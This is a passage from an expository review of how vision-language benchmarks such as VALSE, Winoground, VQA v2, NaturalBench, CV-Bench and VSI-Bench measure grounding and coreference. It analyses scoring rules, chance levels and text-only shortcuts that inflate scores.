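or about 9 points either way, so the true figure could be anywhere from 60% to 78%. The standard score, with a margin of about 3 points, falls inside that range. Two models would need to differ by well over 10 points on the clean set before the difference meant much.

Four generative models reached pairwise averages of 79% to 88% in 2024. These averages include coreference, but *FewMMBench* has more specific results. Dogan and colleagues took all of its coreference items from VALSE, and several models, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL2.5-8B-MPO and the Idefics models, often scored above 90% on them.

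Solved examples in the prompt generally helped. Random examples worked about as well as ones that resembled the test item, and going from four examples to eight usually added little. Including written-out reasoning in the examples gave no consistent benefit and slightly lowered some models' scores. These results suggest that the examples mostly taught the models the format of the task.

Dogan and colleagues conclude that recent models have largely captured coreference. The models score about as high as the crowd workers' estimated 90%, so they have little left to gain on these items. However, high scores alone don't establish that the items require coreference.

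### What an item demands

In "A woman is driving a motorcycle. Is she wearing a helmet?", the only candidate for "she" is "a woman". If the photograph shows one person, a model can answer correctly by checking whether anyone is wearing a helmet, without connecting "she" to "a woman" or even using the caption. The item is harder if the picture also shows a bystander in a helmet, but VALSE's selection rule requires only that the question contain a pronoun.

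In the question "Is this outside?", "this" refers to the scene, not to an earlier noun. VALSE deliberately includes such cases, which test whether a model can connect a word to an image but not whether it can link two mentions. In other items, the pronoun is ambiguous, but the ambiguity doesn't affect the answer. For example, one caption describes sunflowers in a vase, and the question is "Is it inside?" The pronoun could mean the vase or the whole scene, and the answer is "yes" in both cases.

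An invented pair of items illustrates what a stricter test might look like. Suppose a photograph shows a woman in a helmet lifting a bareheaded girl onto a motorcycle.

- A woman lifts a girl onto a motorcycle. She is too small to climb up alone. Is she wearing a helmet? (No.)
- A woman lifts a girl onto a motorcycle. She is strong enough to do it with one arm. Is she wearing a helmet? (Yes.)

The photograph and the final question are the same in both items, and only the middle sentence shows who "she" is. A model that only looks for a helmet will answer "yes" twice and get one item right. A model that reads only the text can work out who "she" is but not whether she is wearing a helmet. To get both items right without a lucky guess, a model must work out who "she" is and find that person in the photograph.

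A model may well resolve every pronoun in VALSE, connecting "she" to the woman each time, but a correct answer isn't evidence that it did. A wrong answer is only weak evidence that it didn't, because the model may have missed the helmet or handled the answer word badly. CLIP, for example, had to compare two long texts that differed only in a final "yes" or "no", and the web captions it was trained on seldom end that way. Its score near 50% probably reflects this more than any trouble with pronouns.

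Running the same items without the captions is an easy way to check how much the link matters. If a model's score stayed the same, the model wouldn't have needed the antecedents.

### Whole chains in spoken descriptions

A more direct approach is to have the model produce the coreference links. Goel and colleagues built a dataset, Coreferenced Image Narratives (CIN), from 1,880 Flickr30k photographs. An earlier project had recorded people describing these pictures aloud while moving a mouse over whatever they were talking about. Annotators marked every phrase in the transcripts that refers to something in the picture, grouped phrases that refer to the same thing into chains, and drew boxes around the things in the pictures. The dataset has 19,587 noun phrases, 1,659 pronouns and 3,310 chains. Under 8% of the mentions are pronouns, so much of the task is deciding whether phrases like "the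 woman" and "a person" refer to the same person.

Goel and colleagues also trained a model without any labelled chains. It estimates, for each mention *m*, the probability *g*(*m*, *r*) that the mention refers to region *r* of the image. Two mentions probably corefer if they point to the same regions:

*f*(*m*, *m*′) = Σ over regions *g*(*m*, *r*) · *g*(*m*′, *r*)

Suppose the picture has two regions, the standing woman and the sitting one. With made-up numbers, the model gives "a person" probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 for these regions, "another woman" 0.1 and 0.9, and "the woman" 0.7 and 0.3. Then "the woman" scores 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62 with "a person" and 0.34 with "another woman". With a threshold of 0.5, the model links it to "a person". Training also encourages the model to follow rules of thumb, such as that phrases with the same last word, or phrases close together, tend to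 corefer. Here both rules point to "another woman", so the evidence from the image has to outweigh them.

*Plug-and-Adapt* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces PA-MCR, a method that needs no training on CIN. It further trains CLIP on other datasets to match triplets such as "woman, holding, sheets" with pairs of image regions. A program then extracts triplets from the description, and PA-MCR scores how well each mention matches every region, based on the region's appearance and the category an object detector assigned to it. Mentions with similar scores across the regions go into one chain. PA-MCR has 149 million parameters, compared with about 8 billion for Qwen2.5-VL.

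Scoring chains is harder than scoring yes/no answers. Wu and colleagues use three measures, each combining precision and recall into an F1 score. MUC counts correct links between mentions. B³ compares the group the system gave each mention with that mention's true group. CEAF pairs the system's groups with the true groups and measures their overlap. The main score, CoNLL F1, is the average of the three.

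| System | Input | MUC | B³ | CEAF | CoNLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | Text only | 36.7 | 83.7 | 77.5 | 65.9 |
| SA-MCR (trained on CIN) | Text and image | 41.4 | 80.3 | 78.4 | 66.7 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Text and image | 41.2 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 69.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Text and image | 36.3 | 89.0 | 84.4 | 69.9 |
| PA-MCR | Text and image | 39.3 | 90.3 | 86.5 | 72.0 |

(The MUC score of Qwen2.5-VL follows from its average and its other two scores.) The comparison has no human score.

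A CoNLL score of 72.0 should be read against the fairly high score a system can get without linking any mentions. Suppose a description has ten mentions, of which three form one chain and seven stand alone. A system that leaves all ten separate scores 0 on MUC because it finds no links. On B³, its precision is 100% and its recall is (7 + 3 × 1/3) / 10 = 80%, for an F1 of 89%. Its CEAF score is 83%, so its CoNLL score, the average of the three, is 57%. A similar pattern appears in practice with LLaVA-OneVision, another model in the comparison, which scored 11.2 on MUC but 83.8 and 78.8 on the other two measures.

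MUC is therefore the most informative measure of linking, and SA-MCR and Claude 3 Haiku both score higher on it than PA-MCR. PA-MCR's advantage comes from the two measures that reward leaving single mentions unlinked. Wu and colleagues seem to average scores over descriptions, since their MUC F1 for PA-MCR is below both its precision and its recall. If so, descriptions with no links to find might lower every system's MUC score, and a score of 40 may be less bad than it sounds.

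Wu and colleagues' results are mixed on how much the image matters, though they stress its importance. Older text-only systems had MUC scores under 8, while Goel and colleagues' model, which uses the image, reached 19.2. But Qwen2.5 reached 36.7 from the text alone, slightly more than the related Qwen2.5-VL did with the photographs. Most links in these descriptions can apparently be guessed from the wording, so cases like the woman with spectacles are probably a minority.

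In another experiment with a similar result, they hid a growing share of the image regions from PA-MCR. Its accuracy at locating the mentions fell quickly, but its coreference score held up until about 70% of the regions were gone. They present this as robustness, but it also means that a good coreference score doesn't show that the model found the right person in the picture. Bounding boxes give a more direct check, and there PA-MCR located 49.7% of pronouns and 41.7% of noun phrases correctly, compared with 46.4% and 40.9% for Qwen2.5-VL. Pronouns may be easier to locate because they often refer to people, who tend to appear large and are easy to detect.

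### Matching an object to its written record

It is hard to tell why a model failed on photographs of people, since it may have misread the scene before it tried to link anything. Alonso, Azkune and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Struggle to Align Entities across Modalities*, avoid this by using computer-generated scenes of three to ten simple objects. Their benchmark, MATE, has 5,500 questions and no pronouns. Each picture comes with a written list of the objects and their properties, with one property left out. For example, the list may give every object's name, shape, size and material but not its colour, and the question asks for the name of the red object. The model has to find the red object in the picture, notice that it is the only cylinder, find the cylinder in the list and read off its name. Half the questions go the other way, from the list to the picture.

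Five people answered 384 of the questions and got 97.9% right. Guessing would get 22.0%. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 83.3%, ahead of Qwen2.5-VL-7B at 80.1% and GPT-4o at 77.8%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may have closed some of the gap.

The control experiments make this result easier to interpret. Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly answered 99.7% of questions that involved only the picture and 99.4% of those that involved only the list. If the main task required only searching the picture and searching the list, and the errors in the two searches were independent, the model should have scored about 99%. It scored 80.1%, so it lost about 19 points in the step between the searches. The wrong answers support this reading, since for most models they nearly always belonged to another object in the scene.

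The number of objects also affected accuracy. In scenes with ten objects, people still got 95.8% right, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 66.0%, or 70.5% when prompted to work step by step. Step-by-step prompting raised Claude's overall score to 86.2% but slightly lowered that of Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

Part of the difficulty is specific to MATE. In some scenes, only the written 3D coordinates distinguish the target object from the others, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B did particularly badly on these. That is a problem with geometry, and understanding a pronoun such as "she" doesn't require coordinates. But the model's accuracy also fell as the number of ordinary properties needed to identify the object rose from one to three, which is closer to what happens when a description partly fits several people.

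### Descriptions that fit nothing in the picture

The one-candidate problem also affects tests in which a model has to draw a box around a described object. If the picture contains only one vase, the model can find it from the word "vase" and ignore the rest of the description. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *GroundingME*, point to this shortcut as a reason recent models exceed 90% on the RefCOCO tests. Their benchmark has 1,005 items on large, crowded photographs. They dropped any kind of object with fewer than three examples in the picture, and the typical item has at least seven. A language model drafted the descriptions, which are usually about 40 words long, and human annotators corrected them.

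In 201 of the items, the annotators changed a detail so that the description matches nothing in the image, and the correct response is to return no box. One item describes a light-haired child in a long-sleeved white shirt and black trousers, but the light-haired child in the photograph wears short sleeves and blue shorts. A model that returns a box for the closest match gets this item wrong.

Li and colleagues tested 25 models. The best, Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B, scored 45.1% overall and 0% on the items with no match. Most of the others also scored 0% on these items, and the highest score was 7.0%, by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Since a fifth of the items have no match, a model that always draws a box can't score above 80%. On the 804 items with a match, Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B scored 56.4%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of the models that did well on VALSE's coreference items, scored 15.1% overall, but many of the objects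 here are tiny or half hidden, and it may not have detected them. The comparison has no human score. On a sample of 50 items, the annotators' agreement averaged 0.69, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so people would probably make some mistakes too.

Models that score 0% may still notice mismatched details, as their written reasoning suggests in at least some cases. When Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B reasoned before answering, it sometimes noticed that the child's sleeves and trousers were wrong, assumed that the description contained an error, and drew the box anyway, as people often do when a friend gets a detail wrong. This was incorrect because the instructions allowed an empty answer. Reasoning raised the overall scores of the seven models tested with it by 4.7 to 7.4 points. Even with reasoning, Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B rejected only 5.7% of the unmatched descriptions on average. This rose to 15.9%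 when a second copy of the model compared 16 of its attempts and picked the best-reasoned one.

Li and colleagues got a larger improvement by training the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B on a mixture of true and altered descriptions from RefCOCOg. When the mixture had two altered descriptions for every true one, the model rejected 97.3% of new altered descriptions of the same kind. On GroundingME, its rejection rate rose from 0% to at most 27.9%, while its accuracy on items that do have a match fell from 38.8% to 33.0% or less. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model being more likely to return no box, whatever the description.

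## VQA and Winoground: items built in pairs

In the invented motorcycle example, two items shared a photograph and a question but had different answers, so a shortcut that solved one failed on the other. Researchers began using such pairs after building a large test without them. For *VQA* (2015), Agrawal, Lu and colleagues collected 614,163 questions about 204,721 COCO photographs. They asked crowd workers to stump an imaginary smart robot with questions that anyone looking at the picture could answer, and told them that each question should need the picture to answer. Ten other workers then answered each question, usually in one word. A model gets full marks if at least three of the ten gave the same answer as it did, and partial marks if one or two did.

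### What a model could answer without the photograph

The best model in the original VQA paper scored 57.75%, and a version of it that received only the questions scored 50.39%. Answering "yes" to everything scored 29.66%. People scored 83.30% with the picture and 40.81% without it, almost ten points below the question-only model. That model had learned from the training questions which answers VQA's workers tended to give, whereas the people had only general knowledge.

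For some kinds of question, the image didn't help. In a breakdown by opening words, a question-only model scored 43.78% on "how many" questions and 86.50% on "is there" questions. With the image added, the scores fell to 40.33% and 86.37%.

Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, give the answer statistics behind these scores. "2" is correct for 39% of the questions that begin "How many", and "yes" is correct for 98% of those that begin "Is there a clock". For questions that begin "Do you see a", a model that always answers "yes" scores 87%. The workers could see the photograph while they wrote the questions, and people seldom ask whether there is a clock tower in a picture unless they can see one. Researchers have run similar text-only audits on newer tests such as CV-Bench and VSI-Bench.

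### Two photographs for each question

The answers have to vary for each individual question. If "yes" and "no" were equally common only across the whole dataset, a model could still learn to answer "yes" to questions about clocks. *Yin and Yang* (2015) varied the answers to yes/no questions about clip-art scenes by adding, for nearly every question, a closely related scene with the opposite answer.

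Photographs are harder to alter, so Goyal and colleagues looked for existing ones. For each question in VQA, they showed a worker the 24 COCO photographs most similar to the original. The worker picked one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other workers then answered the question for the new photograph. The resulting dataset, VQA v2, has about 1.1 million combinations of a question and a photograph.

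The balance is imperfect. For 22% of the questions, workers found no suitable photograph among the 24, often because the object was small or the alternative was rare, as with bananas that aren't yellow. In about 9% of cases, the new photograph had the same majority answer as the old one.

The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column is for models retrained on a balanced set about as large as the original one.

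| Model | Original test | Balanced test | Balanced test, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 48.2 | 41.4 | 41.5 |
| Baseline with image | 54.4 | 47.6 | 49.2 |
| HieCoAtt | 57.1 | 50.3 | 51.9 |
| MCB | 60.4 | 54.2 | 56.1 |

MCB, which had won the 2016 VQA competition, fell by 6.1 points, and its score on yes/no questions fell from 81.2% to 70.4%. The question-only model fell by 6.8 points, so MCB's lead over it stayed at 12 to 13 points. One would expect this if MCB used the images about as much as before and lost only the points it had gained by guessing from the text.

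Even on the balanced test, a question-only model can score well above zero, because it can get one photograph in each pair right. Giving credit only when both answers are right removes this advantage. *Graph-Structured Representations for Visual Question Answering* (2016) scored clip-art pairs this way, so a question-only model would get 0%. The model still had to answer each scene separately, so it couldn't gain by forcing its two answers to differ. By the same standard, HieCoAtt got both photographs right for only 13.5% of VQA v2's pairs, and 17.7% after training on balanced data.

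VQA v2's training and test questions still have similar answer distributions. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, therefore rearranged the data into VQA-CP, where the common answers differ between training and test. In one version, the most common answer to "what sport" is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test. The MCB model scored 59.71% on VQA v2 but only 36.33% on the rearranged version.

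### Winoground: the same words in a different order

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) pairs captions as well as photographs. Each of its 400 items has two photographs and two captions that contain the same words in a different order. For example, one photograph shows some plants surrounding a lightbulb, and the other shows a lightbulb surrounding some plants. Four experts in vision and language wrote the captions and chose the photographs from Getty Images. The name comes from Winograd schemas, pairs of sentences in which a small change alters what a pronoun refers to. In "The councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence," "they" refers to the councilmen, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated," it refers to the demonstrators.

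A model gives each of the four combinations of caption and photograph a score:

| | Photograph 1 | Photograph 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Caption 1 | *a* (true pair) | *c* |
| Caption 2 | *b* | *d* (true pair) |

The three measures are:

- text score: the model picks the right caption for each photograph, so *a* > *b* and *d* > *c*
- image score: the model picks the right photograph for each caption, so *a* > *c* and *d* > *b*
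- group score: all four of these comparisons come out right.

Each measure is the percentage of items that pass. A model that ignores word order fails the text score because it gives both captions the same score for any photograph. A model that ignores the photographs also fails it, because it scores the same caption higher both times.

The chance levels assume that the four scores are independent random numbers. The text score requires two comparisons that have no number in common, and each comes out right half the time, so chance is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The same holds for the image score. The comparisons in the group score overlap, so their probabilities can't be multiplied in the same way. To pass, *a* and *d* must be the two highest of the four numbers. Six pairs are possible, all equally likely to be the top two, so chance is 1/6, or 16.7%.

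### Early scores, and how people were tested

| | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 89.50 | 88.50 | 85.50 |
| Chance | 25.00 | 25.00 | 16.67 |
| VinVL | 37.75 | 17.75 | 14.50 |
| FLAVA (matching version) | 32.25 | 20.50 | 14.25 |
| CLIP | 30.75 | 10.50 | 8.00 |
| ViLBERT | 23.75 | 7.25 | 4.75 |
| VisualBERT | 15.50 | 2.50 | 1.50 |

None of the models that Thrush and colleagues tested beat chance on the image score or the group score. A model can do worse than chance if it gives one photograph higher scores than the other regardless of the caption, because it then picks that photograph for both captions and fails the item. When both photographs came from the same series, most models had a group score of 0%.

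The crowd workers saw one photograph and one caption at a time and said whether they matched. At least ten workers judged each combination, and the share who said "yes" was its score, so the human figures describe pooled judgements. These figures may be too low, because in some items both captions are acceptable and one merely fits better. For example, all ten workers accepted "the kid with the magnifying glass looks at them" for both photographs in its item. Thrush and colleagues expected substantially higher scores from people who could see both photographs and both captions at once.

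### Items that are hard for other reasons

In *Why is Winoground Hard?*, Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022) examined all 400 items and found that 229 had one or more features that made them easier or harder for reasons other than word order.

| Feature | Items | Example or explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The swap changes the meaning of a word or idiom | 30 | "banana split" |
| A caption fits both photographs, or neither quite | 46 | Only a side-by-side comparison settles it |
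| A crucial detail is hard to see | 38 | The colour of someone's eyes |
| Unusual photograph | 56 | An unrealistic scene |
| Unusual wording | 50 | "the water rests below the sail" |
| Reasoning or outside knowledge | 78 | Knowing that lizards are cold-blooded |

CLIP's image and group scores were both 0 on the items with hard-to-see details. It did best on items where the swap changes a word's meaning, which are also the items where understanding word order matters least. But scores were also low on the 171 items with none of these features, so the faulty or unusual items explain only part of the failure.

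Diwan and colleagues also had the models search all 800 captions for the one that matched each photograph. If word order were the only difficulty, the true caption and its reordered version should nearly always rank in the top two. CLIP ranked the true caption in the top two for only 47.9% of photographs, and LXMERT for 6.9%. In another experiment, they added paraphrases so that the two captions no longer shared all their words. CLIP's group score rose only from 9.50% to 9.75%. Diwan and colleagues concluded that the main difficulty is probably connecting the text to the image.

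*Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (Li, Koh and Du, 2024) compares CLIP with generative models that use CLIP's own image encoder, unchanged. CLIP picked the right caption for both photographs in 27.8% of Winoground's items, and the best generative model did so in 46.3%. The encoder must therefore capture details that CLIP's similarity score doesn't use.

### Does the group score hide ability?

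Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, argue that the group score systematically underestimates models. They propose a different rule, GroupMatch, which counts an item as correct if the true pairing has the higher total:

*a* + *d* > *b* + *c*

If an item has *a* = 0.30, *b* = 0.28, *c* = 0.25 and *d* = 0.26, the model picks the right caption for each photograph. But it gives photograph 1 the higher score for both captions, so it fails the image score and the group score. It passes under GroupMatch because *a* + *d* (0.56) is greater than *b* + *c* (0.53).

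Chance rises to 1/2 because two captions can be paired with two photographs in only two ways, and random numbers are equally likely to produce either. The table gives Winoground results in percent. The last two columns correct for guessing as in earlier sections, but use each rule's chance level.

| Model | Group score | GroupMatch | Group score, corrected | GroupMatch, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
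| CLIP-B16 | 7.25 | 60.00 | below 0 | 20 |
| SigLIP-B16 | 10.25 | 67.00 | below 0 | 34 |
| SigLIP-L16 | 13.00 | 69.50 | below 0 | 39 |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.75 | 91.38 | 64 | 83 |

The new rule is easier, but it also reveals some real ability. On 400 items, the standard error of a random guesser's score is 2.5 points, so even CLIP's 60% is four standard errors above chance. GroupMatch detects this ability because it cancels out general preferences. If a model adds 0.05 to every score for photograph 1, perhaps because the picture is sharper, then *a* and *b* both rise by 0.05 and the comparison of totals doesn't change. A preference for one caption cancels out in the same way. GroupMatch therefore tests whether the model's scores respond to the match between caption and photograph, as Winoground's items are meant to do.

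But GroupMatch is also lenient. Any item that passes the text score or the image score passes GroupMatch too, since adding the two inequalities for either score gives *a* + *d* > *b* + *c*. With random numbers, 1/4 + 1/4 − 1/6 = 1/3 of items pass this way, and another 1/6 pass GroupMatch while failing both the text score and the image score. For example, with *a* = 0.40, *b* = 0.27, *c* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.25, the model gives its lowest score to caption 2 with the photograph it describes, but the item still passes GroupMatch because *a* is high enough to compensate.

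GroupMatch also uses the fact that each caption belongs to exactly one of the two photographs. Someone who asks a model about a single picture can't supply that information. Pairwise and single-item accuracy on VALSE differ in a similar way. BakLLaVA could choose between two captions but rejected every caption it was given alone.

Zhu and colleagues describe GPT-4.1's 91.38% as the first result to surpass human performance on Winoground, but they compare it with the human group score of 85.5%. The published human scores are enough to show what happens when people get the benefit of the same rule. The share of items on which the crowd workers passed the text score, the image score or both is

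89.5 + 88.5 − 85.5 = 92.5%,

and all of these items pass GroupMatch. The human GroupMatch score is therefore at least 92.5%, slightly above GPT-4.1's, though the gap is within sampling error. Under the group score, people lead by 85.5% to 69.75%.

Zhu and colleagues defend the comparison by pointing out that a correct matching can always be turned into a correct group score. This is done by training the model on the pairing it has just chosen until its four scores agree with that pairing. But this training adds no knowledge of the pictures, and it would reinforce a wrong pairing just as strongly.

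In the method that gives the paper its name, the model matches the photographs and captions in every item, then trains on the 15% to 30% of matches it is most confident about. It repeats this with a lower confidence threshold until it has covered nearly the whole test, without being given the right answers. This raised SigLIP-B16 from 67% to 72.5% on Winoground. The method also helped on tests with a single photograph per item, including What'sUp, which uses photographs of objects in different positions. GroupMatch and the group score are identical on these tests, so a more lenient scoring rule can't explain those gains. However, the model has trained on the test's own photographs and captions, so the gains show what it can learn from them more than what it could do beforehand.

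### NaturalBench: two photographs and two questions

*NaturalBench* (2024) combines VQA's questions with Winoground's two-by-two design. Its developers searched collections of captioned photographs, including Flickr30k, for pairs of photographs that models such as CLIP matched with the wrong captions. ChatGPT then wrote questions with different answers for the two photographs, and human annotators removed faulty ones. Each item has two photographs and two questions, and a model gets full credit only if all four answers are right. The four answers are separate two-way choices, so chance is (1/2)⁴ = 1/16, or 6.3%. GPT-3.5, tested without the photographs, did no better than chance even after training on half of the benchmark's questions and answers. The same kind of training raised its scores well above chance on six popular benchmarks.

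| | Single answers | One question, both photographs | All four answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.5 | 94.6 | 92.1 |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.1 | 73.4 | 55.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2 | 67.5 | 47.3 |
| GPT-4o | 81.6 | 64.4 | 39.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 68.9 | 39.6 | 14.8 |
| Chance | 50.0 | 25.0 | 6.3 |

The scores for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro date from 2025, as does GPT-4.1's on Winoground, and newer models have since replaced all three.

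The same dispute over scoring arises here. A further analysis in *NaturalBench* adjusted the threshold between the two possible answers separately for each item, so that the model had to give each answer exactly twice. GPT-4o's score rose from 40.5% to 75.6%. The score expected from chance also rises, from 1/16 to 1/6, but that accounts for only a small part of the gain. The original score therefore missed much of what the model could distinguish, because the model tended to repeat the same answer. *NaturalBench* presents the gain as evidence of bias and keeps the original scores as its main results, because the adjustment departs from the task of answering one question about one photograph.

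Newer models seem less likely to repeat an answer when the photograph changes. If a model's mistakes were independent, its chance of getting all four answers right would be its single-answer accuracy to the fourth power. For LLaVA-1.5-13B this gives 22.5%, well above its actual 14.8%, as expected if it often repeats answers across photographs. For o3 it gives 55.0%, almost exactly its actual score. Most of the 37-point gap between o3 and people on full items therefore comes from o3 getting about one answer in seven wrong, compared with one in forty for people.

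## CV-Bench and VSI-Bench: answering without looking

Pairing photographs stops a model from scoring well by repeating an answer, but suitable pairs are hard to find, and most benchmarks, including CV-Bench and VSI-Bench, don't use them. Their questions cover counts, depth, distance and order in ordinary rooms and photographs, and programs generated nearly all of them from templates. Some of the benchmarks' creators later measured how many of the questions a model can answer correctly from the text alone.

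### How the two tests work

Tong, Brown and colleagues (2024) built CV-Bench for *Cambrian-1*, a study of visual encoders in generative models. They had run models on existing benchmarks with and without the images, and the images raised scores by less than five points on four of the benchmarks, including MMMU. They wanted a test that depended more on vision. CV-Bench has 2,638 multiple-choice items, and the team checked each one by hand.

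| Task | Items | Source of images | What the model must say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 788 | COCO, ADE20K | How many objects of one kind there are |
| Spatial relation | 650 | COCO, ADE20K | Whether one object is left or right of another, or above or below it |
| Depth order | 600 | Omni3D | Which of two objects is closer to the camera |
| Relative distance | 600 | Omni3D | Which of two objects is closer to a third |

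Coloured boxes on the image mark the objects a question refers to when this could be unclear. In the depth items, one object counts as closer only if its farthest corner is nearer to the camera than the other object's nearest corner by a set margin, so no item depends on a small difference in depth.

VSI-Bench, introduced in *Thinking in Space* (2024) by Yang, Yang and colleagues, uses 288 videos in which a camera moves through a home, office or factory. The videos come from collections that also include labelled 3D scans, and a program used the scans to work out the answers to most of the 5,130 questions. The eight tasks are counting objects; estimating object size, room size and the distance between two objects; picking the object closest to another; giving directions from an imagined position; ordering objects by when they first appear; and filling in the turns of a route. People wrote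 only the routes by hand.

Four of the tasks have numerical answers, which can earn partial credit. The scoring rule compares the model's error, as a share of the true value, with ten tolerances from 50% down to 5% in steps of five points. The score is the share of tolerances that are larger than the error. If a room has three chairs and the model answers "2", its error is 33%, which is below four of the tolerances (50%, 45%, 40% and 35%), so the answer scores 40%.

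People averaged 79% on a sample of 400 questions. The best model in 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 33 points lower. By 2026, *SpatialSpeak* reported 73.0% on the full test for a model with only 4 billion parameters, trained on large amounts of spatial data. Because this is close to the human score, it is important to know how much of the test requires the video.

### Knowledge and statistics

*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of shortcut. Knowledge-based shortcuts use what a language model learned before it was given the test, such as the usual height of a refrigerator. Statistical shortcuts use patterns in the test's questions and answers.

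Over half of the counts in VSI-Bench are "2". This is partly a side effect of the design, since Yang and colleagues left out objects that appear only once, and most rooms don't contain many of the same thing. *ReVSI* (2026), which rebuilds the benchmark, puts the share at 53% and reports that a model answering "2" every time would score 62%. Partial credit explains the difference. The answer "2" earns 40% when the true count is 3 and nothing when it is 4 or more, so if *p* is the share of 3s,

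0.53 + 0.4 × *p* = 0.62, which gives *p* ≈ 0.22.

Three quarters of the counts are therefore 2 or 3.

Object sizes are also predictable. The dishwashers in VSI-Bench average 90.4 cm in their longest dimension, with a standard deviation of 3.4 cm, so a model that always answered "90" would get nearly full marks on questions about their size. *Beyond 3D VQAs* (2026) averaged the object and room sizes in VSI-Bench's answers and found that these averages, supplied as text, were enough to solve a significant part of the benchmark.

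In CV-Bench's depth items, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that include them, while bookcases are the closer object in none of their 42. This is probably because bookcases stand against walls, with most other things between them and the camera. Someone who had never seen the test might guess this too, so there is no sharp line between general knowledge about rooms and the statistics of the test.

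An ordinary blind test can miss statistical shortcuts because the model has no way of knowing which answers are common. Yang and colleagues ran one on VSI-Bench and concluded that the video was essential, because GPT-4o's average fell from 34.0% to 14.5% and blind models generally did worse than a program that gives each task's most common answer. But LongVILA-8B, which happened to favour "2", scored 47.5% on counting without seeing the video.

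The way researchers remove the image also affects the result. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) replaced each CV-Bench photograph with a blank picture, and models tended to answer "0" to the counting questions. That answer is reasonable for a blank picture, but it is the correct option for only 0.1% of the questions. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 16.0%, below the 23% expected from guessing, so its blind score shows little about how much the text alone reveals about the answers.

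### The Test-set Stress-Test

Brown and colleagues' solution is to let a text-only model learn the patterns. The question-only models of the VQA era did this with a separate set of training questions, but most newer benchmarks publish only a test set. The Test-set Stress-Test therefore uses the test questions themselves:

1. Divide the questions at random into five equal parts.
2. Train a text-only language model, Qwen2-7B, on four of the parts. It gets the questions, the answer options and the correct answers, but no images.
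3. Test it on the remaining part. For a multiple-choice question, the score is the probability that the model gives to the correct option. For a numerical question, it is the partial-credit score described above.
4. Repeat with each of the other parts held out in turn, and average the scores.
5. Subtract the score that Qwen2-7B gets on the same questions without this training.

On VSI-Bench, each round of training includes about 450 counting questions, most with the answer "2", so the model learns to favour "2" on questions it wasn't trained on. The subtraction in the last step largely cancels out what the model had learned before this training. For example, if it could already estimate the height of a refrigerator, that ability raises both scores.

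| Benchmark | Untrained | Trained on the other parts | Gain | GPT-4o without images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 | – |
| VSI-Bench, multiple choice only | 25.5 | 39.1 | +13.6 | 34.0 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 | 44.8 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 | – |
| Video-MME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 | 46.6 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3 |

(Brown and colleagues computed the gains from unrounded scores. The GPT-4o column gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions it got right, which isn't directly comparable with the other columns.)

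MMMU and VSI-Bench have opposite problems. GPT-4o answered over half of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the pictures, but training Qwen2-7B on the test barely helped, so models that answer MMMU questions without the pictures rely mainly on general knowledge. On VSI-Bench, Qwen2-7B did poorly before training and much better afterward.

MMStar serves as a control. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024), which introduced it, found that many benchmark questions don't need their images and that test items had leaked into training data. MMStar's developers excluded questions that language models could answer blind, then reviewed the rest by hand. The 1,500 questions they kept aren't all about everyday scenes; 710 come from collections of mathematics, science and college-level questions, according to *Losing Visual Needles in Image Haystacks* (2024).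 An untrained blind model scores about the same on MMStar (24.2) as on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions (25.5). MMStar looks sounder only after training, which raises the blind model's score by 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench.

The gains depend somewhat on how the test is run. Questions about the same video can share answers, but keeping all the questions about one scene in the same part of the data lowered the VSI-Bench gain only to 17.0 points. The CV-Bench gain is less stable, varying between about 13 and 18 points from run to run. A stronger text-only model might also find patterns that Qwen2-7B missed.

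On CV-Bench, *SpatialThinker* (2025) lists GPT-5 at 85.9% with the images, about 26 points above the trained text-only model, so GPT-5 must get a good deal of its score from the photographs rather than from such patterns. It scored 94.5% on spatial relations and 92.2% on depth order but only 68.3% on counting, slightly below the older Gemini 1.5 Pro's 70.4%.

### Training on questions from the same templates

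Developers train models on new questions made with the benchmark's templates, and these questions carry the same patterns as the test. The Stress-Test therefore measures a realistic threat, even though evaluated models don't normally train on the test's answers. Brown and colleagues generated 10,000 such template questions about other rooms and used them to fine-tune LLaVA-Video-7B, a generative model. The table shows its scores on VSI-Bench and on VSI-Bench-Debiased, a version with the more predictable questions removed, before and after fine-tuning.

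| | VSI-Bench, with video | VSI-Bench, blind | Debiased, with video | Debiased, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 36.7 | 25.9 | 31.3 | 20.3 |
| After fine-tuning | 57.1 | 44.7 | 48.7 | 32.0 |

Fine-tuning raised the VSI-Bench score by 20.4 points when the model was given the video and by 18.8 points when it wasn't. A developer who looked only at the first figure would probably report a large improvement in spatial reasoning, even though most of that improvement was possible without the video.

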